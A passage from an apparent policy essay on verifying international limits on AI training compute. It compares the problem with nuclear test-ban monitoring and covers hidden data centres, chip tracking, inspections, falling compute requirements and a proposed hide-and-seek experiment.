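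Both kinds of evader need time to prepare, and the monitor may notice them doing so. It is less likely to notice preparations for a data centre disguised as an industrial building than for one under water, because the equipment can arrive in normal deliveries and the staff attract no attention. Teague and colleagues add that a site on land may be easier to detect once it is running, but they think the easier construction makes up for that for the evader.

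The supply of chips helps monitors because only a few companies can make advanced ones. The salt and granite in which a state could hide a nuclear test are common, and Baker notes that even uranium comes from more sources than chips do. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if monitors tracked every new chip into a supervised site, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Monitors would measure the output of chip factories and compare it with what arrives at declared sites.

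Chips made before an agreement are like the cavities left by old Soviet explosions in that the state already has them and cannot openly make more. But analysts know where the cavities are and nobody can move them, whereas a state can move untraced chips by lorry.

Baker describes rules in older arms treaties against deliberate concealment from satellites, such as covering mobile missiles with nets. An AI agreement could similarly forbid states from disguising cooling equipment or power lines. A monitor that found a disguised site could then report a violation without proving what the computers were doing.

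### The Kara Sea and false accusations

A search for hidden data centres would produce many false alarms. Suppose a monitor screens 10,000 industrial sites, one of which is a secret data centre, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Even if it finds the real one, it also has about 100 innocent sites to investigate. Baker compares the solution to pooled medical testing, in which a cheap method picks out suspected cases and a more reliable one checks them.

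Clearing a state falsely accused of undeclared AI training would be harder than clearing Russia was in 1997. Seismologists used recordings from Finland and Norway, which Russia could not alter, to establish that the Kara Sea event was far from the Russian test site. With AI, the accused state would itself hold most of the evidence about its computing. Harack and colleagues conclude that outsiders can learn the broad outlines, such as investment in chips or power, but cannot reliably learn what the chips compute.

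Inspectors would therefore have to visit, and an innocent state might refuse because the building houses intelligence or military work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, faces a similar problem. Baker explains that the agency can in theory report a state merely because it cannot verify that state's compliance. In practice, the agency seems to wait for clearer evidence of a serious violation. The parties to an AI agreement would have to decide in advance how to interpret a refusal.

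### A run leaves little behind

IAEA inspectors can also take samples. At three suspected sites in Iran, according to Baker, they found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. He sees no obvious AI equivalent. The waves from a nuclear test last only minutes, but independent stations record them permanently. A data centre gives off heat only while it runs, and the trained model is a file that the operator can copy elsewhere and delete.

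The length of a training run partly makes up for this, because the monitor can look more than once. If it has a 5 percent chance of discovering a site each month, it has a 71 percent chance over two years. A state that trains more slowly weakens the signal but gives the monitor more time. A whistleblower might also report the run early enough for it to be stopped before the model is finished.

But the operator can pause the run. The IAEA gives 24 hours' notice of some inspections, which is enough time to save a half-trained model and switch the computers to other work. A three-day pause would lengthen a month-long run by about a tenth. Removing thousands of chips in a day is much harder, so inspectors should look for the chips rather than expect to find the run in progress.

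### A fixed limit loosens every year

If better training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor r each year, a capability that takes C₀ today will after t years take

C = C₀ / rᵗ

The rate is uncertain, so the table uses three assumed values. It starts from a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today, or about 8,000 H100s running for a year.

| Assumed yearly fall | Compute needed after 3 years (FLOP) | H100s for a one-year run after 3 years | Years until 16 H100s can do it in a year |
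|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 9.0 |
| By a factor of 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 300 | 5.7 |
| By a factor of 10 | 10²³ | 8 | 2.7 |

The 8,000 chips draw about 10 MW, near the level below which satellite detection becomes unreliable. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, training a model of the same capability would take about 3.5 MW a year later. By then, a limit fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP would allow models that would have needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year earlier.

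The compute needed for a given AI capability is falling faster than anything test ban monitors had to deal with. States still need tests of several kilotons to trust a new thermonuclear weapon, while the instruments for detecting tests have improved. The Geneva experts of 1958 expected their network to detect 1 kt, and by 2012 distant stations could detect about 90 tons in Asia, an elevenfold improvement in 54 years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it drops elevenfold in a little over two years.

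Baker suggests lowering the limit as methods improve, but each cut brings smaller sites under the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten call the limit at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden sites to reach that point first. Checking declared chips and tracking new ones depend less on the limit, although they cost more as the number of sites grows.

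A secret project would benefit from the yearly fall only if it knew the better methods. If the agreement also slowed research, or if laboratories stopped publishing, the limit would loosen more slowly.

### An experiment in hiding and finding

Project Cowboy was useful because its crew fired similar charges in cavities and in solid salt, so the results could be compared directly. An experiment on hidden compute could use the same approach. One team would operate sites openly and then in disguise, while a second team searched the region without knowing how many sites it contained.

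It could proceed in stages:

1. The hiding team installs electric heaters in ordinary buildings. Heaters drawing 1.3 MW give off as much heat as a site with 1,000 H100s and cost far less, so they could stand in for chips as TNT stood in for nuclear bombs.
2. The team replaces some of the heaters with real chips, which it has to buy, deliver, connect and repair without attracting attention.
3. The searchers begin with satellite images and later receive electricity records, then sales and customs data, and finally the right to inspect a few buildings.
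4. At a declared data centre, the hiding team mixes a secret training run with ordinary jobs, and the searchers try to find it.

The region should also contain factories, cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres, since a search that flags every warm building would otherwise look successful.

For each size of site and each level of access, the teams should report how many sites the searchers detected, how many they correctly identified, how many false alarms they raised, and how long they took. The teams could then calculate an equivalent of the decoupling factor by dividing the power at which searchers find half of the disguised sites by the power at which they find half of the open ones. If those figures were 30 MW and 3 MW, the factor would be 10.

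Testing more disguised sites gives a more precise estimate of the chance of finding one. If the searchers missed all of 30 sites, the teams could be 95 percent confident that this chance was below about 10 percent. If there were only three sites and the searchers missed them all, the teams could be 95 percent confident only that it was below 63 percent.

Murphey's objection to Cowboy would apply here too, because results from 1 MW sites may not hold at 100 MW. The experiment would also provide little evidence about informants, because staff who know the exercise is authorised have no reason to report it, and the hiding team could not threaten them as a state might. Baker and colleagues already call for pilot programmes and for "red teams" that try to defeat proposed checks. The fourth stage would be an example of this, though the search of a whole region goes further than their proposals.

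### Where the analogy may mislead

One objection to applying test ban lessons to AI is that nuclear monitors measure something physical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could check for differences in the warheads. No comparable method can establish in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. This objection is strong against rules about what a model can do, but weaker against a compute limit, because inspectors can count chips and measure power. However, compute is only a rough guide to the danger.

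The test ban's record could also create too much confidence. Baker cites the detection of all six North Korean tests as evidence that the monitoring network works, but North Korea announced those tests. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the wider debate, notes that some researchers doubt AI verification can become as robust as nuclear verification. It interprets growing interest in controlling chips as recognition that traditional methods may not work for AI.

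There may also be too little time to build a similar system for AI compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the nuclear non-proliferation system took decades to build and still has gaps. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, judging that five years of serious effort could make it possible to verify rules on data centre computing, though nobody could do so today. They also argue that digital checks need not be harder than physical ones, since cryptography already secures communication across the internet. But their plan relies on verification hardware inside data centres and on a computing centre that both sides have checked. Test ban monitors work mostly from a distance, so a government that copied them would probably invest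 too much in remote sensors and too little in negotiating access.
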